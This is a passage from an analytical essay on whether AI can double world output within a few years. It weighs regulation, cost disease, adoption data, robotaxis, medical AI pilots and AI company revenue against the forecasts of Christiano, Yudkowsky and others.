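In the count of US industries, the closed group produced 25% of output and the partly closed group 35%. If AI can enter the partly closed industries, the second row applies, and a doubling requires the other three quarters of the economy to grow 26–32% a year. If it can't, the last row applies, and a doubling is impossible at an elasticity of 0.5. Much of the disagreement between Shulman and Yudkowsky therefore depends on whether an industry counts as open when a doctor or lawyer passes on a machine's advice.

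The elasticity matters just as much, and nobody knows it well. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3. At that value, closing a fifth of the economy is enough to prevent a doubling, while at 0.7 it would take about three quarters. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites US estimates between 0.45 and 0.87, but those are for substitution between workers and machines, while Jones and Tonetti's figure is for substitution between the tasks that go into production. Neither measures how readily people would accept more manufactured goods in place of better housing.

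### Dourado's four industries

In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, the economist Dourado asks what happens if AI changes everything except the economy. He points to housing, energy, transport and health, where he thinks rules limit output more than a lack of intelligence does. AI might help a utility run its grid more efficiently, but it doesn't get a power station approved. In medicine, the biggest gain would come from reducing the cost of bringing drugs to market, much of which comes from trials and approval.

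Dourado also points to computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and Dourado thinks this is still true after the internet and the smartphone. He says that the smartphone era has been the most stagnant period for US productivity in the last century, and that anyone who predicted that online video would add little to growth would have been right.

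Dourado's four industries make up about 30% of US output if they include all real estate and construction, so the row for s = 0.3 fits his argument closely. If none of the four grew, total output could more than triple at an elasticity of 0.5, but could rise by only about two thirds at an elasticity of 0.3. Stagnation in these industries would therefore prevent a doubling only if people were very unwilling to substitute other goods and services, or if the rules in other industries were nearly as strict.

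In the LessWrong discussion *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a reader replied that semiconductors could speed up growth even if all of Dourado's industries stagnated. The reader calculated that the chip industry would become the main source of faster growth by around 2040 if it grew by 30% a year, and by around 2030 if it grew by 100% a year. This is Christiano's argument about compute in another form. But the calculation holds only if prices stay roughly fixed. If chips are 1% of output and the elasticity of substitution between chips and everything else is 0.5, an infinite supply of chips would raise total output by 1%.

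That account is also incomplete, because a chip running AI is more than another product for people to buy. It can do the work of an accountant or a designer, and so raise output in many industries at once. How much it raises output depends on how many of those industries allow its use, so the closed share still matters to the calculation.

### Cost disease

The ceiling exists because the relative price of open goods falls faster than their output grows. With s = 0.3 and an elasticity of 0.5 again, multiplying open output by 3.5 cuts the price of open goods to about a twelfth of its old level relative to closed goods. People buy 3.5 times as many open goods at a twelfth of the relative price, so closed goods grow from 30% of spending to 60%. This is the cost disease that Shulman allowed for, also called the Baumol effect after the economist William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

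Total growth depends on these shares, so it slows as the open industries, which are improving fastest, make up less of the total, even if their own growth stays steady. If open output grows by 37% every year, total output grows by 23% in the first year, 18% in the third and 12% in the fifth.

Farming is the classic case. Machines made food so cheap to produce that agriculture's share of output in rich countries has fallen to almost nothing. Computing may be another. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the economist Charles Jones's point that an ordinary computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. US growth stayed at about 2% a year, though someone who foresaw these gains in computing power in 1970 might well have predicted an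 economic revolution.

Cost disease doesn't make people poorer. In the example they have twice as much as before, even though most of their money now goes on rent and hospitals. Coey (2025) argues that AI could transform broad parts of the economy and greatly improve living standards even if total growth is slow, and calls the question of whether total output stagnates mostly a distraction. That may be right for consumers' welfare, but the doubling test depends on total output.

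### What the formula leaves out

Closed industries would still grow. If half the economy is closed and that half's output rises by 25% over the four years, total output can double even at an elasticity of 0.5, though the open half would have to grow by 50% a year, which is still an enormous boom. The "never" in the table therefore depends on closed output not growing at all.

Workers who lose their jobs to AI elsewhere could produce the extra output in closed industries. Erdil and Besiroglu work out an extreme case in which AI does an unlimited amount of every task it can do, and all the people and other resources this frees move to the remaining tasks. If s is the share of tasks AI can't do and the elasticity is 0.5, output rises by a factor of 1/s², compared with 1/s if nothing moves. If AI can't do 10% of tasks, output rises 100-fold instead of tenfold. If it can't do half of them, output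 quadruples instead of doubling.

Whether people can move in this way depends on the rule. A law that forbids AI to teach children still lets schools hire former accountants as teachers, so the number of lessons can grow. Much of medicine and law is regulated similarly. Housing, Yudkowsky's favourite example, is different because a planning law that caps the number of homes stops extra workers from building more. Even where the law allows people to move, retraining a large part of the workforce within four years would be hard, and extra nurses would need hospitals to work in.

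New goods can raise the elasticity. Some patients will take medical advice from a chatbot instead of visiting a doctor, and good enough virtual meetings replace some flights. Trade also helps, since a country that bans robot factories can still import what they make. Both are reasons to treat the figures for an elasticity of 0.3 as pessimistic over a decade or more, though people have less time to change their habits over four years.

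### Models with bottlenecks

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, first published in 2017) builds cost disease into a model of automation. Production in the model requires many different tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below one. In one simulation, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Almost all tasks are eventually automated, yet growth settles at a constant rate and workers still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks that only people can do have become so valuable.

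This result explains how two centuries of automation could fit with steady growth, but it depends on a strong assumption, that automation is the only kind of technical progress. When Aghion and colleagues let the machines keep improving as well, and had automation proceed just fast enough to hold the shares of income constant, growth accelerated. If AI does every research task, output in their model becomes infinite at a finite date. With an elasticity below one, automating only some of those tasks doesn't have this effect.

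In a later paper, Jones and Christopher Tonetti calculate how much "weak links", the tasks that hold back the rest, limit total output. They first suppose that software, about 2% of US output, becomes infinitely productive. Output would rise by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. They then suppose the same for half of all paid work, which accounts for a third of output, as a stand-in for everything a remote worker could do on a computer. Output would rise by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, rise by half at 0.5, and more than triple at 0.75.

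They also estimate that the US would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if no new task had passed from people to machines after 1950, while existing machines kept improving. A law that freezes automation in an industry would have a similar effect there, so the estimate gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that rules can be very costly. But the estimate is shaky, because the economists relied on ChatGPT to date when machines took over each task, and the 87% falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1.

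Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If instead machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% in 2040. Simulated income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

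The second case would probably pass Christiano's test. The paper's rough approximation to it is an accelerating curve of the form C / (T − t)^a, where a is about 0.94, well above the 0.5 that the test requires. Each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. In this model, weak links delay the explosion by decades but don't make it sudden, because automation spreads through the economy step by step.

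Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even the fast case is too slow. In the version the post discusses, growth reaches 13% by 2040, but Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation to raise it to at least 30% by then. The objection seems fair, because the model takes its fastest pace from the history of computers, which has no precedent for AI that can do a whole job at once.

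Epoch AI, a research group, gets much higher numbers from a different model (*GATE*, 2025). In this model, spending on chips and research makes AI more capable, AI takes over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. Potlogea and Ho (*AI and explosive growth redux*, 2025) report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and that growth above 30% requires automating something like 50–70% of them. They had expected cost disease to hold growth down more than it did.

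The default settings also imply 23% growth in 2027 and $25 trillion of investment in AI in 2025, neither of which the researchers consider realistic. So they added obstacles: investors who are unsure how far automation can go, developers who capture only part of the value of their research, and workers who never move to another task when AI automates theirs. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it passes 30% around full automation. At 12%, output takes about six years to double, which is too slow for the test, though faster growth would follow.

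*GATE* leaves out regulation, and lists rules against automating certain occupations, such as lawyers and judges, as a possible addition to a future version. In the model, AI can also do physical work without anyone having to build robots first. The results are good evidence that ordinary cost disease needn't prevent very fast growth, but they don't show what happens when the law keeps AI out. Jones and Tonetti don't model regulation directly either, although the tasks in their model that always need a person could stand for tasks that the law reserves for people.

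Published forecasts of the extra growth from AI differ by a factor of about a hundred, from about 0.3 percentage points a year in work from the European Central Bank and the OECD to 30 points in GATE (Cunningham, 2025, *Forecasts of AI growth extended*). Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Most economists take them very seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists about a world where, by 2030, AI matches highly competent chief executives and robots can do every task in an automated factory. Their median forecast for US growth in that world was 3.5% a year, which would double output in 20 years.

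That forecast is hard to defend on cost disease alone, because it would require a large closed share, a very low elasticity and hardly any movement of workers, all lasting for decades. Slow adoption could explain part of the forecast, as could doubt that such AI would work as well as it does in the scenario.

### Would the rules give way?

So far the closed share has been a fixed number. The most common reply to Yudkowsky and Dourado is that it wouldn't stay fixed. On this argument, governments can tolerate bad rules when removing them would raise annual growth from 2% to 3%, but not when it would raise growth to 20% or 30% and a neighbouring country is already growing that fast.

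In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI argued about how far closed industries can hold down total output. They asked whether AI able to do most or all human work would raise economic growth at least tenfold, to about 20% a year, for a decade or more. Besiroglu gave this a 65% chance and Clancy 10–20%.

Clancy's reason was "a billion little bottlenecks". American car makers usually have to sell through dealers, builders need planning permission and environmental reviews, drugs need trials, autonomous aircraft need clearance, and plumbers and cosmetologists need licences. There are also non-legal obstacles, since crops take time to grow and people like to watch human athletes. Clancy thought these obstacles would together slow explosive growth, but he didn't think any one of them would prevent it. Cost disease also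 applies here, because industries without obstacles might see explosive progress, but their products would become cheap and no longer make up much of GDP.

Besiroglu accepted that rules would keep AI out of some services. But he thought the chance to multiply output many times would create a far stronger incentive to remove or get round the rules than there was for nuclear power or genetic engineering. The cost of training a given AI system was falling by about 60% a year, so enforcing restrictions would soon require unprecedented surveillance. He also suggested that the people who profit from AI might come to control regulation once human labour had lost most of its value and bargaining power.

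Clancy answered that these arguments assume AI is already very powerful. If bottlenecks keep its effects modest, voters never see the growth that is supposed to change their minds. This is the weakest point in the case that the rules will be loosened, because voters would have to see the gains first, and in the closed industries the gains become visible only after the rules change.

A permissive industry or country could break the circle by going first. Erdil and Besiroglu, who cite Yudkowsky's objection, expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than nuclear energy regulation. They think countries would coordinate, but imperfectly, because AI could bring military as well as economic power. They also describe how Britain tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and companies from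 exporting machinery. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

The British case shows how hard it is to stop other countries from getting a technology they want. Yudkowsky worries about countries that could have the technology but refuse to use it, and smuggling does little to overcome a planning committee's refusal. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation is unlikely to prevent growth of 30% a year, but they accept that it may delay such growth. A ten-year delay hardly matters over the whole century they are considering, but it could decide the result of the doubling test.

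Imitation takes time even if it works. Suppose a country with a tenth of world output allows AI in every industry and grows by 25% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. After four years the country's economy is 2.4 times as large, but world growth has averaged only about 6%. If every other government then copies it overnight and immediately gets the same growth, it takes nearly three more years before world output has doubled over the preceding four. That is almost seven years after the first country's decision, and these assumptions are optimistic about how quickly governments would act and growth would follow.

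Cost disease increases both the pressure for reform and the resistance to it. In the example with 30% of the economy closed and an elasticity of 0.5, raising closed output by 1% adds 0.3% to total output at first and 0.6% once the total has doubled, so bad rules do the public more and more harm. But the closed industries then take 60% of an economy twice the size, so landlords, hospitals and licensed professionals together earn four times as much as before for the same output. They would have far more to lose and more money to lobby with. Health care has taken a growing share of American spending for decades, and governments have not given up medical licensing.

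Competition between countries is probably the stronger force where AI affects military power, as it does in chips, energy and manufacturing. It is much weaker in housing or schools, because one country's planning reforms don't threaten another. So the industries most likely to open are largely the ones where Christiano expected growth to start. The closed share would probably fall, but not to zero.

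The timing of regulatory change also matters. Besiroglu pointed out to Clancy that bottlenecks can make growth more explosive later, because productivity gains accumulate while the bottlenecks last and raise output all at once when the last one is removed. Suppose half the economy is closed, the elasticity is 0.5, and output in the open half rises tenfold over eight years. Total output rises by only 82%, so it can't have doubled in any four of those years. If the rules then end abruptly and the closed half catches up within two years, total output more than doubles in the first year, and the world fails Christiano's test although AI improved steadily throughout. But if governments start to loosen the rules halfway through the eight years, and closed output grows by 16% a year from then on, total output doubles over the second four years and the world passes.

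## What AI has added to output so far, in open and restricted industries

By December 2026, AI could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and it had proved one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. World output was still growing by about 3% a year. If law is the main barrier to AI adding to output, as Yudkowsky argued, companies should have adopted AI quickly where the law permits it and slowly where it doesn't.

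A fair comparison of open and restricted industries has to hold AI's capability constant. AI writes code far better than it lays bricks, so the difference in what it adds at a software company and a building site is poor evidence about the effect of planning law. Better comparisons are between places with different rules for the same product, or between permitted and forbidden uses within one industry. Driverless taxis and medical prescriptions allow rough comparisons of this kind.

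### What businesses report

In early May 2026, 19.8% of US businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The table lists each industry's AI use and its legal position from the earlier count of US industries. The rankings without percentages come from the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which uses national data from the same survey.

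| Industry | Businesses using AI | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | open |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | partly open |
| Professional services | among the highest | partly open |
| Private education | among the highest | partly open |
| Manufacturing | lower half | open |
| Retail | about 14% | open |
| Construction, transport | among the lowest | partly open |
| Farming | among the lowest | open |

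The kind of work explains differences in AI use between industries better than the law does, because present AI is most useful to people who work at a desk. Banks and insurers need licences and answer to several regulators, yet they are more than twice as likely to use AI as shops, which need no permission to operate. Farming, also an open industry, ranks near the bottom for AI use.

The survey counts any use of AI, so a bank that summarises documents counts the same as one that automates its lending. The law could allow the first use and block the second. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, better shows how deeply businesses use AI. Among businesses that use it, 57% do so in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66% use it only to help people with their tasks. 2% of firms have cut jobs because of it. These figures cover every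 industry, so licensing rules are unlikely to be the main reason that use is so shallow.

Large companies are more likely to use AI. The share of firms using it is 18%, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the unweighted share is 50–60%. Many people also use AI at work without their employer having decided to adopt it. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 37% of US workers were using generative AI by August 2025.

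AI use is growing, but more slowly than the survey figures suggest. At the start of 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that actual use in June matched those plans. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from whether firms used AI to produce goods or services to whether they used it in any business function, including drafting emails, so the later figures of 17–20% do not show that use doubled in under a year. Between December and May, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees and hardly changed among smaller ones.

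Christiano expected growth to start in factories and chips, and the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) offers some support for this. Among the large industries it tracks, workers' use of generative AI was highest in finance and professional services but had grown fastest over the past year in manufacturing. However, factory employees asking chatbots for help is still far from factory automation.

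### Software and customer service

Nobody needs a licence to write most software, and AI is very good at writing it. GitHub, the Microsoft company that hosts much of the world's code, used AI agents to rebuild the program that runs its coding assistant. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that this took about three and a half months and produced more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work and estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

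The gain is hard to find in output. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that US spending on software grew at an annual rate of 9.6% in the third quarter of 2026, which is fast but not extraordinary. Part of the problem is measurement. Statisticians value the software that a company writes for itself mainly by what it cost to write, so a rewrite that needs a tenth of the usual labour can count as less investment. Code that is easy to produce also adds little until somebody finds a valuable use for it. Law has hardly limited AI in software. The main limit was capability until recently, and now the limits seem to be checking the code and deciding what to build.

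Customer service also has few rules against using AI to answer calls, but it has changed more slowly. Companies have had capable chatbots for several years, yet Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call centre employment was only 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. That is a fall of about 2% a year, and AI may not be responsible for all of it. In the Philippines, contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association's figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

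Call centres are an open industry using technology that customers already know, yet their number of workers has barely changed. This counts against the claim that law is the main barrier. Cost, unreliable answers and customers who insist on talking to a person are more likely explanations. It is too early to apply Christiano's test of whether costs fall as expected when an industry halves its workforce, because call centres are nowhere near halving theirs.

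### Driverless taxis and trucks

Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in 14 American cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The company doesn't publish its fleet size by city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of more than 3,600 vehicles in total. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

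These businesses are still tiny compared with the economy. At $20 a ride, the California service would take in about $370 million a year, less than 0.04% of the roughly $1 trillion that US transport and warehousing adds to output each year.

Driverless ride services are one of the better tests of the objection because the rules differ from state to state while the driving software is much the same. California requires permits from two agencies before a company may charge for driverless rides, yet the state has well over half of the vehicles in Bloomberg's count, mostly in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Arizona has required far less, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, almost a year before Yudkowsky made his objection. Six years after it opened, the Phoenix service has a little over 500 vehicles.

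Arizona's law can't explain that pace. Waymo first had to show that its cars were safe on more kinds of road, and it needs an expensive vehicle for every few dozen rides a day. Hubbard also reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, so each paid mile costs the company almost as much as two miles of driving.

Robotaxi service can expand quickly once a city is ready, and people don't seem to need years to get used to robotaxis. On 1 September Waymo began admitting people in San Diego and Tampa who had signed up in advance, and by 14 October anyone there could hail a car, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Later that month the company added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

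Law does affect which cities have the service. New York, Boston and Washington are missing from the list, and New York State still required a person at the wheel in 2025. Winter weather may partly explain why northern cities get the service later, though Denver has snow too. For driverless taxis as a whole, capability and cost seem to have been the main limits so far, with law decisive in a few large cities. If the cars keep getting cheaper and better, those cities will account for more of the missing service, and the objection will fit the facts better than it does today.

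China has a very different approach to permitting driverless taxis, but its services are not far ahead of America's. Baidu, the largest operator there, said that it was completing more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025, about the number of paid rides that Waymo had reported that spring. Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in the spring of 2025, which Texas allowed. Within weeks the truck's manufacturer asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat, although no regulator had asked for this.

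### Medicine

Medicine fits the objection much better. On 5 October 2026 a pilot began in Utah that lets AI from a company called Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) explains how supervision loosens in stages:

| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
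| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

The AI may choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, but a renewal follows a doctor's earlier decision to prescribe.

Nolla describes the pilot as the first of its kind in the US. Its software would presumably work just as well on a teenager in Nevada, so the difference between the two states is that only one permits its use. This is the clearest case in the record of law preventing AI from doing something it can do.

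The first stage of the pilot follows the route Shulman described, in which a licensed doctor passes on a machine's advice. By the last stage, most patients receive a prescription that no doctor has looked at, so the number of patients no longer depends on the number of doctors. Utah also measures progress in patients instead of years. A popular service could get through the first 500 in a few weeks, whereas a three-year waiting period would be no shorter if the AI did well. If other regulators copied this design, the deployment lag could shrink as AI improved, even in medicine.

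They would have to copy it many times, though, because each additional group of drugs and each additional state needs its own decision. Acne creams are also among the least dangerous prescription drugs. Five years after the debate, one state has opened a very small part of the industry.

Most AI in medicine needs no such permission, because a doctor remains responsible for the decision. The American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors use AI, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points out that this includes turning dictation into notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before, though no law forbids it. Narayanan and Kapoor list malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices among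 the restraints on doctors. Unlike a ban, liability lets doctors use AI but makes them pay if it is wrong, so more reliable AI would weaken this restraint without any change in the rules.

Some medical AI has also worked badly. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually happens because somebody already suspects an infection. A regulator who required a trial in real hospitals would have delayed the tool for a good reason.

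### Construction

Construction ranks near the bottom of the business surveys, and the first obstacle there is technical rather than legal. AI can help with drawings and schedules, but robots still can't do most of the work on a building site. Abolishing planning permission would let people build more houses, but they would still have to do most of the work themselves.

The AI boom is making houses harder to build. US investment in housing fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and Rainey says data centres crowded it out. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) describes widespread reports of businesses that can't find construction workers, and notes that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Deportations have worsened the shortage of workers.

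American governments have permitted huge data centres for AI, despite Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody is allowed to build anything. This supports Christiano's claim that growth would start in industries that people overlook when they talk about housing. But such a boom can soon run short of chips and labour, even without regulatory limits. Computer prices, which usually fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter.

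### Slow adoption without a ban

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect much of this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, however its abilities change in the meantime. They divide the process into four stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing new methods, turning them into products, getting people to use the products, and changing organisations and laws to suit. A breakthrough in methods does little to speed up the changes to organisations and laws.

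Their main historical example is the electric motor. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners who installed it found that it wasn't much more efficient. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently and giving them more freedom. No law had prevented these changes, but owners had to find out by trial and error what worked.

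Safety concerns also slow the adoption of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models are harder to test for every situation they may encounter, so organisations that make serious decisions are wary of them. Driverless cars took over two decades to develop for a related reason. They couldn't learn on real roads by crashing millions of times, the way a chess program can learn by playing millions of games against itself in hours.

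The essay also explains why counting users is misleading. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by between 0.125% and 0.875%. Dividing the productivity gains by the shares of working hours gives a gain of 25% for each hour in which people used AI. If that gain applied to all work and people used AI in every working hour, productivity would see a one-time rise of 25%. Wider use of 2024's AI could therefore never have doubled output. AI is much better now, but the calculation shows that slow adoption was only part of the reason growth stayed ordinary.

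Organisational change is the better explanation for call centres and shops, and law is the better one for prescribing. The two are hard to separate in general because, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, governments often use regulation to enforce caution about safety. In their later guide, they also write that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that weren't holding it back, while regulation or other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place. American air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology.

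Rules and habits both lengthen the deployment lag, so at first it makes little difference to the doubling test which of them causes the delay. Once the delay ends, lifting a ban can release the accumulated gains almost at once, whereas companies changing their habits need time to reorganise. If habits are the main cause of delay, output should rise more gradually, which makes a slow takeoff somewhat more likely, provided there is enough time before dangerous AI arrives.

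Christiano would reply that good enough AI could help to reorganise the companies that use it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would remove the limits, because many of them lie outside the AI system. They concede that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they also concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change, which means that even on their account AI could do harm sooner than it speeds up growth.

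### Growth and investment

World output grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, forecasts growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, the Associated Press reports. Total growth over the three years would be about 10%. A four-year doubling requires growth of 19% a year, which would total 68% over three years.

War in the Middle East, not AI, caused the slowdown in 2026. The war has pushed oil above $100 a barrel, and the IMF thinks world growth would have fallen below 3% without strong investment in AI, according to Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*. The benefits are concentrated, with the US and China accounting for more than three quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, and 32 countries now producing 95% of world growth, down from 54 in the IMF's April figures.

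Estimates of how much AI has added to US growth depend on the method, because the national accounts have no separate line for AI, as Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) explains. A data centre full of Taiwanese chips counts as American investment, but statisticians then subtract the chips as imports. Federal Reserve economists put AI's contribution at about 0.73 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%, according to Harici's *AI boom creates analytical challenge for central banks*. Their estimate would have been much larger if they had not subtracted imports.

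The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo gives a higher estimate of about 1.3 points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). The figures in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) imply a lower one, with almost no net contribution in the third quarter, when investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and the whole economy at 3.4%. Investment in computers and software added about as much as imports of computers and chips subtracted. That calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations. None of the three estimates includes the spending of people whose AI shares have gone up, which Baker thinks explains much of the growth in consumption.

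The test concerns world output. A chip made in Taiwan and installed in Texas adds to that total whichever country's statistics record it, so the American figures understate the effect on the world. But even 1.3 points of US growth adds only about a third of a point to world growth, while the gap between 3.1% and 19% is about 16 points.

Nearly all of what AI has added to output so far comes from building it rather than using it. If companies built data centres and then left them idle, output would rise by the same amount this year. This pattern fits Christiano's expectation that growth would begin in the industries that produce computing power, but it is not yet evidence that AI makes the rest of the economy more productive. Trade in AI services is also small. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, puts US exports in the category that covers AI subscriptions at about $22 billion a year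 and imports at $19 billion, and both figures include other computer services.

### Revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Multiplying Anthropic's quarterly revenue by four gives the two companies a combined revenue of about $118 billion a year. The sum is rough because the companies count sales through partners differently, and some of their revenue pays for chips and electricity that other companies produce.

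That is about 0.1% of world output. It is about as much as Yudkowsky allowed for an industry in artificial companions by 2031, less than the hundreds of billions Shulman expected from machine translation alone, and less than a hundredth of the tens of trillions that Christiano thought would make a slow takeoff very likely.

AI revenue is growing quickly, however. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The two companies' combined revenue has therefore grown more than fivefold in a year. In Christiano's simple model, sustained growth above about threefold a year leads to a fast takeoff. If AI started at 0.1% of total output and grew fivefold each year, the first one-year doubling of output would begin in about three and a half years.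 Output would have risen by only a third in the four years before that.

This is not a forecast, since Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter growth fell from 144% to 47% and OpenAI's annual rate hardly changed between September and November. But it shows that a share of 0.1% offers little reassurance. An industry that small could dominate the economy in three or four years or stay small for decades, and the output figures would look the same now in either case.

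Yudkowsky said it would count weakly in Christiano's favour if a single AGI project spent $50 billion, and spending has passed that mark. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in one quarter, which implies costs of about $17.6 billion, or $70 billion a year. Much of that pays for serving customers, so it is debatable whether it all counts as one project. The company has also disclosed about $895 billion of future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which makes the $50 billion mark look low.

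### What each side may claim

Ordinary growth in 2026 is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's, since both men expected it. If Christiano's view implied a 10% chance of clearly faster growth by now and Yudkowsky's implied 2%, ordinary growth would be only 98/90, or about 1.09, times as likely on Yudkowsky's view.

Yudkowsky can fairly say that AI has become very capable without speeding up the world economy. Christiano had said that such a gap would move him toward Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky also correctly predicted that ordinary people still wouldn't be able to buy a car that drives itself everywhere. But he can't claim that regulation explains most of the gap, because shops, farms and call centres are free to use AI and have been slow to change, while banks, which are regulated, have been quick.

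Christiano can say that investment has gone where he expected, into chips, data centres and AI research, and that governments have allowed it. He had also said that a slow-growing AI industry would favour Yudkowsky's view, and the industry has not grown slowly. But a boom in building computers can come before either a slow or a fast takeoff, and nothing in the record suggests that economic growth is heading towards the 50% a year he expected before the most powerful AI.

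Shulman's count of open industries also holds up. The law does leave much of the economy open to AI, but companies have turned out to need several other things besides legal permission.

### Forecasts

Official forecasters do not expect growth to accelerate soon. The IMF's forecast of 3.4% growth in 2027 assumes that the boom in demand for AI will moderate. Its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, estimated that AI will eventually affect around 40% of the world's jobs, so the IMF expects large changes in work without anything close to a doubling of output. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected US growth of only 3.5% even with far more capable AI.

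Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a slow takeoff at 57% in April 2025 on one version of the doubling test and at 61% that September on the other, though the second forecast came from only 45 people. Both forecasts predate the events of 2026. They don't conflict with the IMF's figures, because the question of which doubling comes first might not be settled for decades.

How much the present record counts depends heavily on when the first one-year doubling begins. If it begins at the start of 2030, output must have doubled since the start of 2026 to pass the test. With growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, output would have to grow by an average of 37% a year in 2028 and 2029. Anyone who expects explosive growth that soon should therefore already lean strongly toward a fast takeoff, whatever they think of regulation. If the first one-year doubling begins in 2032 or later, growth in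 2026 and 2027 doesn't affect the result, because those years fall outside the four years before the doubling.

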